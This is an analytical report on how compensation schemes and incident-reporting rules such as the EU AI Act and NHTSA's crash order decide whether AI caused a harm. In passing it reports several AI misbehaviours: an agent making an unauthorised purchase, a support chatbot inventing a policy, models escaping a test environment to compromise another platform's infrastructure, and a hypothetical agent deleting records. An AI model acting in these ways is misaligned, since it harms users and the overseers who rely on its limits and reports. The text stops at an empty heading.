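# Deciding Whether a Harm Was Caused by AI: Causal Presumptions in Compensation and Incident Reporting

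## Presumptions of causation and where AI harms would need them

A presumption of causation is a legal rule that treats causation as established once someone proves certain simpler facts. Governments adopt such rules when harms are real, causes are hard to prove, and officials still have to decide who gets paid. In the United States, a person who develops a listed injury within a set time after a listed vaccine can recover without proving that the vaccine caused the injury. Comparable rules cover coal miners with lung disease and veterans exposed to herbicides. A body that compensates people for AI injuries or collects reports of AI incidents faces the same difficulty, because it has to decide in each case whether an AI system was the cause, often long before the evidence is complete.

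### A missed tumour

Suppose a woman has a mammogram at a hospital that uses AI software to screen the images. The software rates her scan as clear, and the radiologist, who makes the final decision, agrees. Twenty months later another doctor finds a tumour, now larger and harder to treat.

Her ordinary remedy is a tort claim, a civil suit for wrongful injury. She would need to show that the tumour was visible on the first scan, that the radiologist would have caught it if not for the software's rating, that somebody breached a duty to her or supplied a defective product, and that an earlier diagnosis would have improved her outcome. Each step requires records and expert witnesses, and she could fail at any of them. *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (Sie, 2025) argues that a patient who cannot show a breach of duty has no tort claim, however serious the injury.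 Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics in *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that suits against doctors and hospitals follow established patterns, but courts have hardly any earlier cases that show how to hold an AI tool to account.

Litigation over automated systems can take years. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). This was the first time an American jury had found a carmaker liable for an Autopilot-related crash, according to Haykel (2025) in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue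 that the arrival of AI advice in medicine is one more reason to compensate errors without asking who was at fault.

### General and individual causation

The woman's claim raises two causal questions. The first, general causation, is whether a type of exposure can cause a type of harm. In her case, this means whether a wrong AI rating can lead radiologists to miss tumours they would have found unaided. The second, individual causation, is whether that happened to her.

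Good evidence of general causation can leave individual causation uncertain. In an invented example, radiologists working alone miss 100 of every 1,000 tumours, and radiologists using a faulty version of the software miss 150. The software causes missed tumours, but only 50 of the 150 women whose tumours were missed would have had a correct diagnosis without it (assuming that it helped nobody), and their files may look just like the other 100. The probability of causation, meaning the estimated chance that a given harm would not have occurred without the exposure, is one third for each woman. A civil court that requires causation to be more likely than not, and has no other evidence, would deny all 150 claims. Fifty of these would be false denials, decisions that AI did not cause a harm it did cause. A rule that paid everyone would make the opposite error in 100 cases, called false awards,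 so whoever writes a presumption is choosing between these errors in advance.

A no-fault compensation programme pays for listed harms without proof that anyone acted wrongly. This removes the dispute over breach of duty, but causation still has to be settled. It is one of the headings under which Fairgrieve, Borghetti and colleagues compare existing schemes in *Comparing No-Fault Compensation Systems for Vaccine Injury*.

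Such a programme can make causation easier to establish by presuming it. The other side can defeat a rebuttable presumption with evidence of another cause, but no evidence can defeat a conclusive one. Suppose the law presumed that AI caused a missed tumour whenever AI-assisted screening had cleared the patient in the previous 18 months. A hospital could defeat a rebuttable version of this presumption with a log showing that the radiologist had recorded the same negative reading before opening the software's reading. Programmes often collect such rules in a presumption table, an official list in which each entry pairs an exposure with an injury and a time window. Claims that meet an entry are on-table. The woman in the example, whose tumour was found after 20 months, would have an off-table claim and would have to prove causation individually.

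### Four decisions, four levels of proof

Officials may need to decide whether AI caused a harm before they require a report, open an investigation, pay a victim or punish a firm. Evidence that is enough to require a report would be far too little to justify punishing a firm.

A reporting duty should require the least evidence of causation, because a needless report only takes up some staff time, while a missing one can hide a pattern until it has hurt many more people. When the tumour comes to light, the hospital will not know whether the software mattered, so a rule that let it wait until it knew would produce very few reports. Opening an investigation takes more work from everyone involved, so it is reasonable to require more evidence, such as several similar reports or a known fault in that version of the software. Requiring proof of causation at this stage would make no sense, since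 the purpose of investigating is to find the cause.

Presumptions matter most in deciding whether to pay compensation. If an industry levy funds the awards, each contributor loses little when an award is mistaken, but a patient who is wrongly refused can bear the whole loss. This is a reason to pay on weaker evidence than a court would require, though it does not establish how much weaker.

In criminal law, the prosecution must prove its case to a much higher standard than a compensation claim requires, and usually must prove fault as well. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020), one of the earliest fund proposals for AI in general, rejects extending criminal liability by dropping foreseeability, the requirement that the defendant could have anticipated the harm. It calls this "not reconcilable with justifying the imposition of criminal sanctions".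 The same reasoning counts against convicting a developer on a presumption of causation meant to get patients compensated.

A programme should therefore specify what each finding may be used for. If an award to the woman counted as evidence against the developer in a later prosecution, the developer would have a strong reason to fight the award, and the programme would lose the speed that justified it.

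### Why AI strains ordinary proof

Many AI systems do harm only through a person who acts on their output, such as a radiologist who also looked at the scan. The parties can then dispute whether the person or the system caused the harm. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes the same dispute in road accidents. After a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier and killed its driver, the family blamed the design and the company blamed the driver's inattention. When a self-driving General Motors test car struck a motorcyclist, the parties fought over what the human safety driver and the system had each done. Dickinson thinks even the detailed investigation of Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona may not be enough to separate failures of human oversight from failures of the machine.

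The human share of the fault can decide a case. Haykel points out that in four US states and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who was even one per cent at fault recovers no damages.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, sometimes shorten this chain. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without authorisation. The reporter would not need an expert to show that Operator bought the eggs, but he had logged the agent into his grocery account, and a lawyer for the company could argue that this contributed to the loss.

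Several firms usually contribute to one AI output. *Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran 2025) applies to AI what philosophers call the problem of many hands. One company gathers the data, another trains the model, another builds it into a product and another deploys it, and harm can result even if each of them follows the rules. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) gives the example of a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the company that deployed it is the clearer target, and the responsibility of the model's developer remains unsettled. Identifying the responsible firm matters less for compensation than for lawsuits, because a fund that draws on the whole industry must establish that AI caused the harm before it pays, but not whose AI it was.

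Access to records matters in either setting, because the developer or the hospital holds the logs and the patient may not know that they exist. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, an economics paper, adds that developers design both the medical recommendation and the record on which their future liability will depend. A log that shows only the final diagnosis protects a developer better than one that shows the radiologist changing a correct reading after seeing the software's.

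Most of these harms also occur without AI. Radiologists missed tumours long before they had software, and a patient's decline may result from the natural course of the disease or her own failure to follow treatment. The paper shows that ideal liability incentives may be unattainable if the record cannot distinguish those causes from an error by the AI. A single incident can also involve both AI and non-AI causes. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor were repeatedly logged out, and a customer-service chatbot told them that company policy allowed one device per subscription. The policy did not exist, and many customers cancelled. Haykel reports that an unrelated bug had caused the logouts. The chatbot's false claim therefore led to the cancellations, but the bug was responsible for any work users lost when their sessions ended.

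The opacity of AI models, which writers on AI liability often treat as the main difficulty, is a serious obstacle to proving negligence but a smaller one to proving causation. Tran stresses that nobody can trace a harmful output to particular elements among billions of parameters. But a claims officer does not need to know why the software missed the tumour, only that it did and that the radiologist relied on it. Courts already accept claims without a full account of the mechanism. Dickinson recalls that in the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, a federal court let claims go ahead although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise software bug. The harder problems are the human intermediary, the missing log and the background rate of the same harm, which a better explanation of the neural network would not solve.

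### What the fund proposals say about causation

Proposals for AI compensation funds go back at least to self-driving cars. Pearl (2018), in *Compensation at the Crossroads*, suggested a no-fault fund for crash victims, run by a court or federal agency, with published tables of awards. An award table is used to decide how much to pay, while a presumption table is used to decide when to treat the cause as proven. Later writers on AI funds have mostly worked on questions about how much to pay.

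Erdélyi and Erdélyi extended Pearl's idea to AI in general, using deposit insurance for banks as their model. Their "AI guarantee schemes" would pay people who cannot succeed in court because the harm was unforeseeable or because a lawsuit would be too costly or complex. AI firms would fund the schemes in advance, in proportion to their risk, and an agency for each sector would run them. Claimants would state their grounds for an award and give up the right to sue if they accepted the money. When discussing tort law, Erdélyi and Erdélyi use the usual "but for" test, under which conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. They do not say whether an agency should apply that test, or any other, to claims under a scheme. Someone would also have to judge whether a case would fail in court, which looks like the legal inquiry the schemes were supposed to avoid.

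Tran's 2025 proposal is narrower and concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms test products with some rules relaxed. Firms in a sandbox generally remain liable to people they injure, but the relaxed rules make it harder to show that a firm broke one, a problem that *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) also finds in sandboxes for AI legal advice. Tran argues that the state should share the cost of injuries because it designs and supervises the experiment, and proposes a no-fault scheme modelled on vaccine injury programmes. Claimants would not have to prove fault, but the scheme would still look for a causal relationship between the harm and an AI system. Tran leaves how it would establish one to future work, along with the rest of the institutional design. The vaccine analogy is weaker than it seems on causation, because vaccine programmes rely on injuries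 and time windows that officials have specified, and a new AI product in a sandbox has no such history. A sandbox regulator does, however, know which system was running and when. Tran also concedes that existing liability rules have not yet demonstrably held back innovation or produced urgent cases for reform.

Haykel comes closest to abolishing the causal question. Administrators of its proposed no-fault scheme for AI agents would need to verify only that a harm occurred and that it falls within a covered category, such as financial loss from unauthorised transactions. But the category already includes a causal claim, because an administrator who pays for "unauthorised transactions by AI agents" still has to find out whether the agent, the customer or a thief made the transaction. A bank with good logs may be able to do this in minutes, which supports Haykel's suggestion of a pilot scheme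 for financial agents. The same approach would not work for the mammogram. For lawsuits, the report proposes a rebuttable presumption that the developer is liable, but it applies only if the plaintiff shows that the injury resulted from an agent's departure from accepted reliability practice, so the plaintiff would still have to prove causation.

One design from the European discussion is a compensation fund tied to the EU's AI Act. It would cover physical and mental injury from systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the firms that provide or distribute those systems would finance it. Claimants would not have to prove a defect. One assessor would handle simple claims and a panel of three would handle complicated ones, with an official list of compensable injuries to speed up the process. The injury must again be "caused by" a high-risk system, and the design includes no test for deciding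 whether it was.

Two further proposals bear on the woman's case. Sie wants a no-fault programme for medical AI injuries, modelled on the US vaccine programme. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers, rather than a fund, pay for all physical injuries "arising out of the use of AI systems", regardless of fault. That phrase leaves room for dispute over whether a missed tumour arises out of the use of AI when the radiologist would have missed it anyway.

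### The insurance objection

Some critics think a fund is unnecessary because people can insure themselves. First-party insurance, such as a health policy, covers the policyholder's own losses. Dickinson accepts that some people injured by AI will be unable to prove a wrong, but argues that "the more efficient solution is private insurance", which already covers car accidents and medical bills. Dickinson is arguing against no-fault liability, but the point applies at least as well to a fund. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* adds that a business's liability insurer often pays for injuries that the victim's health policy already covers, and that customers pay for both policies.

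Another strength of the objection, which its proponents could emphasize more, is that health insurance avoids the kinds of false awards and false denials described above. A health insurer pays for cancer treatment whether the software, the radiologist or bad luck delayed the diagnosis, so no one has to decide what AI caused.

Private insurance works well for the medical bills of people with good cover, but it does little for the uninsured, for lost earnings outside the policy, or for someone whom an automated system wrongly refuses a loan. Tran (2026) finds it most workable where victims are easy to identify and losses easy to measure, and notes that many countries lack a mature insurance market. Insurance policies can also raise the question of causation again. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of AI exclusions in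 insurance contracts. An insurer that excludes AI losses has to decide which losses AI caused, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

A public fund also has weaknesses. Tran warns that state backing may leave the public with the losses and private firms with the profits. Haykel worries that firms will spend less on safety if a common pool pays for their failures, and that nobody has the loss data needed to set contributions. Haykel and CSIS would both start by collecting incident reports, which requires deciding whether AI was involved even if no fund ever opens. On balance, the insurance objection is a good reason to keep a fund narrow, but it has no bearing on reporting, investigation or punishment.

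### Whether such a fund exists

None of these proposals cites a general AI injury fund already in operation. Their working precedents come from vaccines, oil spills, nuclear power and car insurance. Tran compared the liability rules of five sandboxes and found no state compensation fund in any of them. The EU, British and Saudi rules leave liability with the firms and do not specify what the government owes. Utah expressly disclaims state liability, and Brazil calls for a compensation mechanism without settling who would pay. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in lawsuits but not created a fund. In the United States, CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. These examples do not cover every country's law, so a fund could exist elsewhere.

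Some people injured by AI may already be covered by a broader no-fault scheme. New Zealand has compensated accidental personal injury since 1974, and its scheme covers injuries from medical treatment. A patient there might have to argue that a missed tumour counts as a treatment injury, but she would not have to prove that software caused the miss.

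## Deciding what "caused by AI" has to mean

Unlike a general scheme such as New Zealand's, a programme that covers only AI injuries has to define the link it requires between an AI system and a harm. It has to do this before anyone writes a presumption that the link exists, because nobody can check how often the presumption is wrong until the link is defined.

"Caused by AI" can be defined in roughly five ways. From broadest to narrowest, it can mean that an AI system was present, that it contributed to the harm, that the harm would not have happened without it, that it malfunctioned and the malfunction led to the harm, or that it was the main cause. The order is imperfect at the narrow end because a system can be the main cause of a harm while working as its developer intended.

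### Five causal tests

A case passes the involvement test if an AI system was operating, or someone relied on one, in the relevant period. The American rule that carmakers must report certain crashes if automation was on in the preceding 30 seconds applies this test. The woman with the missed tumour would pass if a record showed that the hospital had run her scan through the software. So would every other patient whose tumour that hospital missed, including those whose radiologist would have missed it without the software. The test can also miss harms that AI did cause, because some AI use, such as a doctor consulting a chatbot on a private phone, leaves no record.

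Under a contribution test, the system must have been one of the causes, though the harm might have occurred without it. The woman would need evidence that the radiologist saw the "clear" rating and gave it some weight. The test is met even if the radiologist was already inclined to pass the scan and the software only reassured them. A claim fails if the radiologist never opened the rating, or if the claimant cannot show what the radiologist looked at. The test's main weakness is that it has no lower limit, because almost any output that a person reads has some influence. Legislators sometimes add an adverb, as in the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade, where imports must have "contributed importantly", but the parties then argue about what the adverb means.

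The but-for test is stricter because the woman must show that the radiologist would have found the tumour if the software had not misled them. A log in which the radiologist marked the tumour, saw the software's rating and removed the mark would be close to ideal evidence. Without one, an official must rely on the radiologist's memory or on statistics about missed tumours. The test also has the odd result that when two causes were each enough to produce the harm, neither counts as a cause, because removing either one would not have prevented it.

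A malfunction test also requires that the system failed to work as it was supposed to. The evidence is specifications, test results and logs, most of which the provider holds. The test excludes harms from systems that work as designed, which are a large category for AI. If the documentation for the mammogram software gives a miss rate of five per cent, a missed tumour may be one of the expected misses.

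Under the last test, AI must have been the main cause. The unauthorised egg purchase by OpenAI's Operator would meet this test, but most cases in which a person acted on AI output would not. The mammogram case would probably fail because the radiologist made the final decision. An official needs all the evidence required for the but-for test and must then weigh the causes against each other. Logs don't show how much each cause contributed, so the finding depends heavily on the official's view of who was responsible.

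### Three baselines

The but-for test is incomplete until someone specifies what would have happened instead. The alternative could be no AI at all, a competent human doing the same task, or the same system working properly.

The choice of comparison can reverse the outcome of every claim. In the earlier invented example, radiologists working alone missed 100 of every 1,000 tumours, and those using the faulty software missed 150. Suppose that with a working version they would have missed 60, all of which the faulty version would also have missed. Comparing the faulty software with no AI gave each woman a probability of causation of one third, which is too low for a civil court. Comparing it with the working version attributes 90 of the 150 missed tumours to the fault. This raises the probability to 60 per cent, and the same court would allow every claim on the same evidence.

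Each baseline suits a different purpose. A regulator that wants to know whether hospitals should use the software can compare it with no AI. When a system takes over a job that already has a professional standard, the natural comparison is a competent human. For compensation, a properly working system is often a better baseline, because the hospital had already decided to use the software and the patient bore the consequences of its fault. But if the provider's own documentation defines "properly working", a provider that promises less has fewer failures to pay for, so a programme would need its own minimum standard.

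### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed attempt so far to put a causal test for AI incidents into law. Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents to national authorities within days of learning of them.

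The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets the phrase as a but-for test, although the wording sounds close to a contribution test. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened "in its concrete form" without it. The word "indirectly" mainly means that a human decision between the AI system's output and the harm does not break the causal link.

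The draft's counterfactual removes the incident or malfunction but leaves the AI system in place, which implies a comparison with a properly working system. The words "in its concrete form" also help claimants. The woman would have had cancer whatever the software did, but the tumour would not have been this size. Read too literally, these words would make the test trivially easy to meet, because a loan refusal that a human sends an hour later would count as a different refusal.

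The draft is less clear about how certain the provider must be. In the same parenthesis, it accepts harm that was "reasonably likely" not to have occurred without the malfunction and harm that was "more probable" not to have occurred. The second phrase suggests a probability above one half, which the first might not require. The lower standard is better for a reporting duty, for the reasons given earlier about needless and missing reports.

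The meaning of "malfunction" is similarly uncertain. The European Commission describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to meet the performance stated in the technical documentation, and it lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. But a classifier that meets its stated accuracy still misclassifies some cases. If each of those errors counts, the test is much broader than the definition suggests.

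Two of the four examples of indirect causation are medical. In one, a wrong analysis of a medical image leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient. In the other, a system rates a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The second example assumes the fact that the woman would struggle to prove. Cases like these may rarely be reported under the AI Act, because Article 73(10) limits reports about AI systems that are medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights.

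In the third example, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan on that basis. The draft does not address whether a loan officer would have refused it too. A single refusal might pass the causal test and still not be reportable, because elsewhere in the draft the European Commission limits fundamental-rights reports to significant interference "on a large scale".

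In the fourth example, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the applications that remain. Whether the but-for test is met depends on how the harm is described. If 30 qualified women are rejected this way for one job and the harm is not getting the job, at most one of them meets the test, and nobody may know which. If the harm is the loss of fair consideration, all 30 meet it.

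The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives hiring as an example of where the opacity of AI systems makes unfairness hard to assess. But an investigator can find out whether gender affects the result by submitting the same CV repeatedly and changing only the applicant's gender, as long as the version in use at the time still exists. Article 73(6) of the Act offers some protection, because it requires providers to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

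The draft limits causation to incidents arising from a system's use for its intended purpose or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes those due to unexpected use or unexpected user errors. This brings foreseeability, a concept from fault-based liability, into what looked like a factual test. A provider could reasonably expect some doctors to trust a rating too much. But the provider will be the first to judge whether it should expect a particular doctor to ignore an on-screen warning, and it has an interest in the answer.

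No final version of the guidance appears to exist as of early December 2026. The European Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final text to apply from 2 August 2026. It had still not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, after a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus was published in July 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also lists the guidance as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that takes account of the amendments. The amendments have made the guidance less urgent by delaying the reporting duty until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring,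 and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

General-purpose models with systemic risk come under a separate reporting duty, which the draft does not interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

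### Five hard cases

The tests disagree most when the system worked properly, when something else could have caused the same damage, or when a person meant to do harm. Two of the cases below come from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, and the others are invented.

| Case | Present | Contributed | But-for | Malfunction led to harm | Main cause | Baseline needed |
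|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound diet plan, to which a friend adds a dangerous fast | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | No | Properly working system |
| Diet plan that lacks a necessary warning | Yes | Yes, if the user would have followed it | Yes, if the user would have followed it | Depends on the specification | Doubtful | Properly working system, with the warning |
| Wrong credit score, where a loan officer would also have refused | Yes | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | Competent human |
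| Two systems that cause harm only in combination | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each | No | Only if taken together | Competent human |
| Cloned voice in a scam, with identical non-AI copies available | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | No | No AI |

In the diet case, a man asks a fit friend how to lose weight. The friend gets a plan from a chatbot, which warns that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. The friend also suggests adding a weekly 24-hour fast. The man has a kidney condition, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital. His doctor testifies that the AI's plan was safe, and medical tests show that the fasting injured him. The right comparison is with what would have happened if the AI had worked properly, and in this case it did. If the plan and the fast had injured him together, the plan would have passed the contribution test, and probably the but-for test, even though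 the AI had not malfunctioned.

Now suppose the chatbot had omitted the warning. The comparison is with a system that gave it, and the result depends on what the man would have done. A man who had ignored one warning would have a weak claim, but most claimants have no such evidence against them. A programme could presume that people follow clear warnings unless the record shows otherwise. Whether the omission is a malfunction may depend on what the provider intended or promised. The European Commission notes in a footnote to the draft that EU medical-device law counts "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer" as an incident, which avoids this difficulty.

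The loan case requires a competent human as the baseline, and the drafters have to decide which human. If the bank's own staff used to turn away applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and they were the baseline, a system that does the same would not count as causing harm. The baseline should therefore be a loan officer who applies lawful criteria.

Two AI systems can interact to cause harm even when neither malfunctions. A triage tool might mark a patient as routine on the assumption that routine patients wait two weeks, while a scheduling tool postpones routine patients whenever the clinic is full, so she waits four months. Both tools worked as documented, yet correcting either tool's error would have prevented the delay. A competent person doing both jobs would have noticed the problem. But if two fraud filters each wrongly flag an account and one flag is enough to freeze it, neither filter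 passes the but-for test alone. A fund that only needs to know whether AI caused the loss can compare what happened with what would have happened if both filters had worked. The OECD's definition of an AI incident refers to "one or more AI systems", so it fits this approach better than the AI Act's "an AI system".

The criminal case is another scenario from Nguyen and colleagues. A fan of an influencer makes several recordings of her voice pleading for rescue from kidnappers and posts them on a forum. The fan makes one with generative AI and the others with conventional voice-cloning software. A scammer plays one of them to the influencer's husband, who sends $100,000. The police cannot tell which recording the scammer used. Since the recordings had the same content, the scam would probably have worked without AI, so the but-for test fails even if the husband heard the AI recording. The result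 would change if only AI could have produced a convincing voice.

Crimes of this kind might also fall outside the draft guidance, because a tool that clones a voice on request is working as designed. The OECD definition would include many of them because it covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI. Counting them makes sense for an incident reporting regime meant to track AI-assisted fraud, but a compensation fund that paid for them all could become a general fund for fraud victims.

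### How people divide fault

The contribution and main-cause tests leave much to the judgement of the official who applies them. The mock-juror study gives some idea of how consistent that judgement would be. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each person two of four scenarios, each involving a $100,000 loss. Two of the scenarios were the diet and the fake kidnapping. In the third, a chatbot reproduced an unpublished novel after an editor uploaded it. In the fourth, an AI agent deleted a shop owner's records while fixing a neighbour's website.

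Participants first learned that fault requires a lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeable harm. They then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. In a second round the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In a third round they could revise their percentages after learning how these would translate into money.

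Just over a third of participants (69 of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both scenarios) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. They did so in 37 to 40 per cent of judgements about the leaked novel and the deleted records. The figures for the kidnapping and the diet were 16 and 10 per cent, even though those scenarios, by design, contained no evidence linking the company's product to the loss. Some people will apparently blame an AI system just because it was present, even after training in the but-for test, and an official applying a loosely worded contribution test might do the same.

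When the AI system was no longer an option, the victim, the user or both were assigned noticeably more fault in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). That figure treats any increase as a shift away from the company, including the increase that results from scaling the three remaining shares up to 100. After allowing for scaling, the proportion is 27 per cent (26 of 95), which better measures a tendency to blame the humans involved.

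Three participants had each assigned 10 per cent of the fault for the leaked novel to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's share in different ways. One gave all 15 points to the company, and another increased the other three shares proportionally. The third raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and cut the company's to 30. The victim's share, and the deduction from any compensation, would then be two and a half times as large as under the first participant's division. A fund that pays specifically for AI harms can avoid this problem by listing the AI system separately on its decision form.

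The study measured fault, which includes duties and carelessness as well as causation, and its participants decided alone, without hearing evidence. Trained claims officers with earlier decisions to follow might well be more consistent. One result is still relevant to the main-cause test. When participants judged that one party had more of the duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if the shares had been shuffled at random. When they judged two parties alike in this respect, the shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent at random. People seem to rank parties fairly well but are poor at assigning them numerical shares. If a programme must use a main-cause test, "the largest cause" would be easier to apply consistently than "more than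 half of the cause".

Any such test creates a threshold, and officials who know what depends on it may be tempted to adjust their findings. Nguyen and colleagues found little of this. In the third round, 10 of 258 judgements crossed the threshold under rules where a small change in fault could eliminate or greatly increase a payment, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without one. Across all the rules, judgements shifted in the victim's favour by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to restore the compensation, and repeated the previous explanation almost word for word. Others who crossed the threshold offered new arguments about the facts and did not mention the money, so requiring written reasons would not reliably expose an adjusted finding.

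## Establishing that an AI system was involved

One attraction of the involvement test is that it leaves officials little room to adjust the finding, which depends on a timestamp. A firm with good records can find out in days whether an AI system was in use, while an expert may need months to apply the but-for test. The involvement test also suits reporting duties, because reports cannot wait until someone has established the cause.

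The test also lets through harms that AI did not cause, so it works best for selecting cases to examine more closely, with causation decided later.

### The 30-second rule

The most developed AI example is the Standing General Order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, issued in June 2021. It requires named carmakers, software developers and fleet operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

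The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A company must report such a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, it must also report a crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow. The report is due within five days after the company receives notice of the crash. Companies with automated driving systems must also file monthly reports of lesser crashes if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must report only if their vehicle hit something or was the only one involved.

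The definitions close several loopholes. Automation counts as engaged even if the driver tried to switch it on and the system refused. A company has notice as soon as it receives an allegation, for example in a lawsuit or a news story, whether or not it has verified the facts. A car that touched nothing still counts as involved in a crash if it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's collision. Because an allegation is enough, the company does not have to decide whether its car really contributed. NHTSA wanted a definition that was "both broad and objective" and left companies few subjective judgements to make, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

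According to the same notice, the 30-second window allows for the time it takes to pass control between the system and the driver, and for "mode confusion", when a driver is unsure whether the system is in control. NHTSA also worries that a different period would make new reports hard to compare with old ones. These are good reasons for having a window, but they do not show that 30 seconds is better than 20 or 60, and the agency has asked for more research on this.

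The 2025 amendment mainly reduced paperwork. The previous version required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and to report every automated-driving crash, however minor. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet the one-day deadline, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on the reports, down from about 31,300.

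### Two crashes

Suppose a driver is using Level 2 assistance when the system disengages. Ten seconds later, the car hits a barrier and the driver goes to hospital. The crash is reportable because the system was on for part of the 30 seconds before the crash. If the rule covered only systems that were on at the moment of impact, this crash would go unreported, and a manufacturer would benefit if its software switched itself off when it detected trouble.

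The report would not establish whether the system caused the crash. In ten seconds the car travels about 290 metres, enough for an attentive driver to stop, though perhaps not for one who believes the system is still steering. An investigator would want to know whether the driver or the software ended the assistance, what warning the car gave, and when the driver first touched the wheel or brake. If the driver had deliberately taken over to change lanes, the system may have had nothing to do with the crash. If the software had disengaged on a bend with only a faint chime, the disengagement could pass the but-for test. If the system had disengaged 40 seconds before impact, the crash would not be reportable, even if the driver had missed the chime and never realised that the assistance was off.

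The window also covers crashes in which the automated car was standing still. In September 2026 a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when a passenger car hit it from behind. The automated system was on, and a passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's filing, which used the monthly category. In July an SUV had hit another Waymo from behind in Las Vegas as the Waymo slowed for a stop sign. Waymo filed that crash in the five-day category because someone went to hospital, as The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* shows. The deadline depended on how severe the injuries were, regardless of who was at fault.

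On the facts in the filing, the Atlanta crash fails the but-for test because a human driver would also have stopped at the light. A fund that paid on involvement alone would make AI companies pay for the other driver's mistake. NHTSA's $1,000 threshold removes many minor cases of this kind, and the agency says it designed the threshold partly to do so. The threshold therefore adds a rough screen for causation to the involvement test.

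A compensation programme could go further and exclude crashes in which another vehicle hit a car that had lawfully stopped, but it would need an exception for automated cars that brake for no good reason. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares automated and human driving, records whether automation was on at impact separately from which vehicle made the contact. It classes a car hit from behind at a light as "struck" even if, according to the crash narrative, the car's abrupt stop was to blame. That is sensible for describing collisions, but a programme that treated every "struck" car as blameless would wrongly deny some claims.

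### Reading the crash numbers

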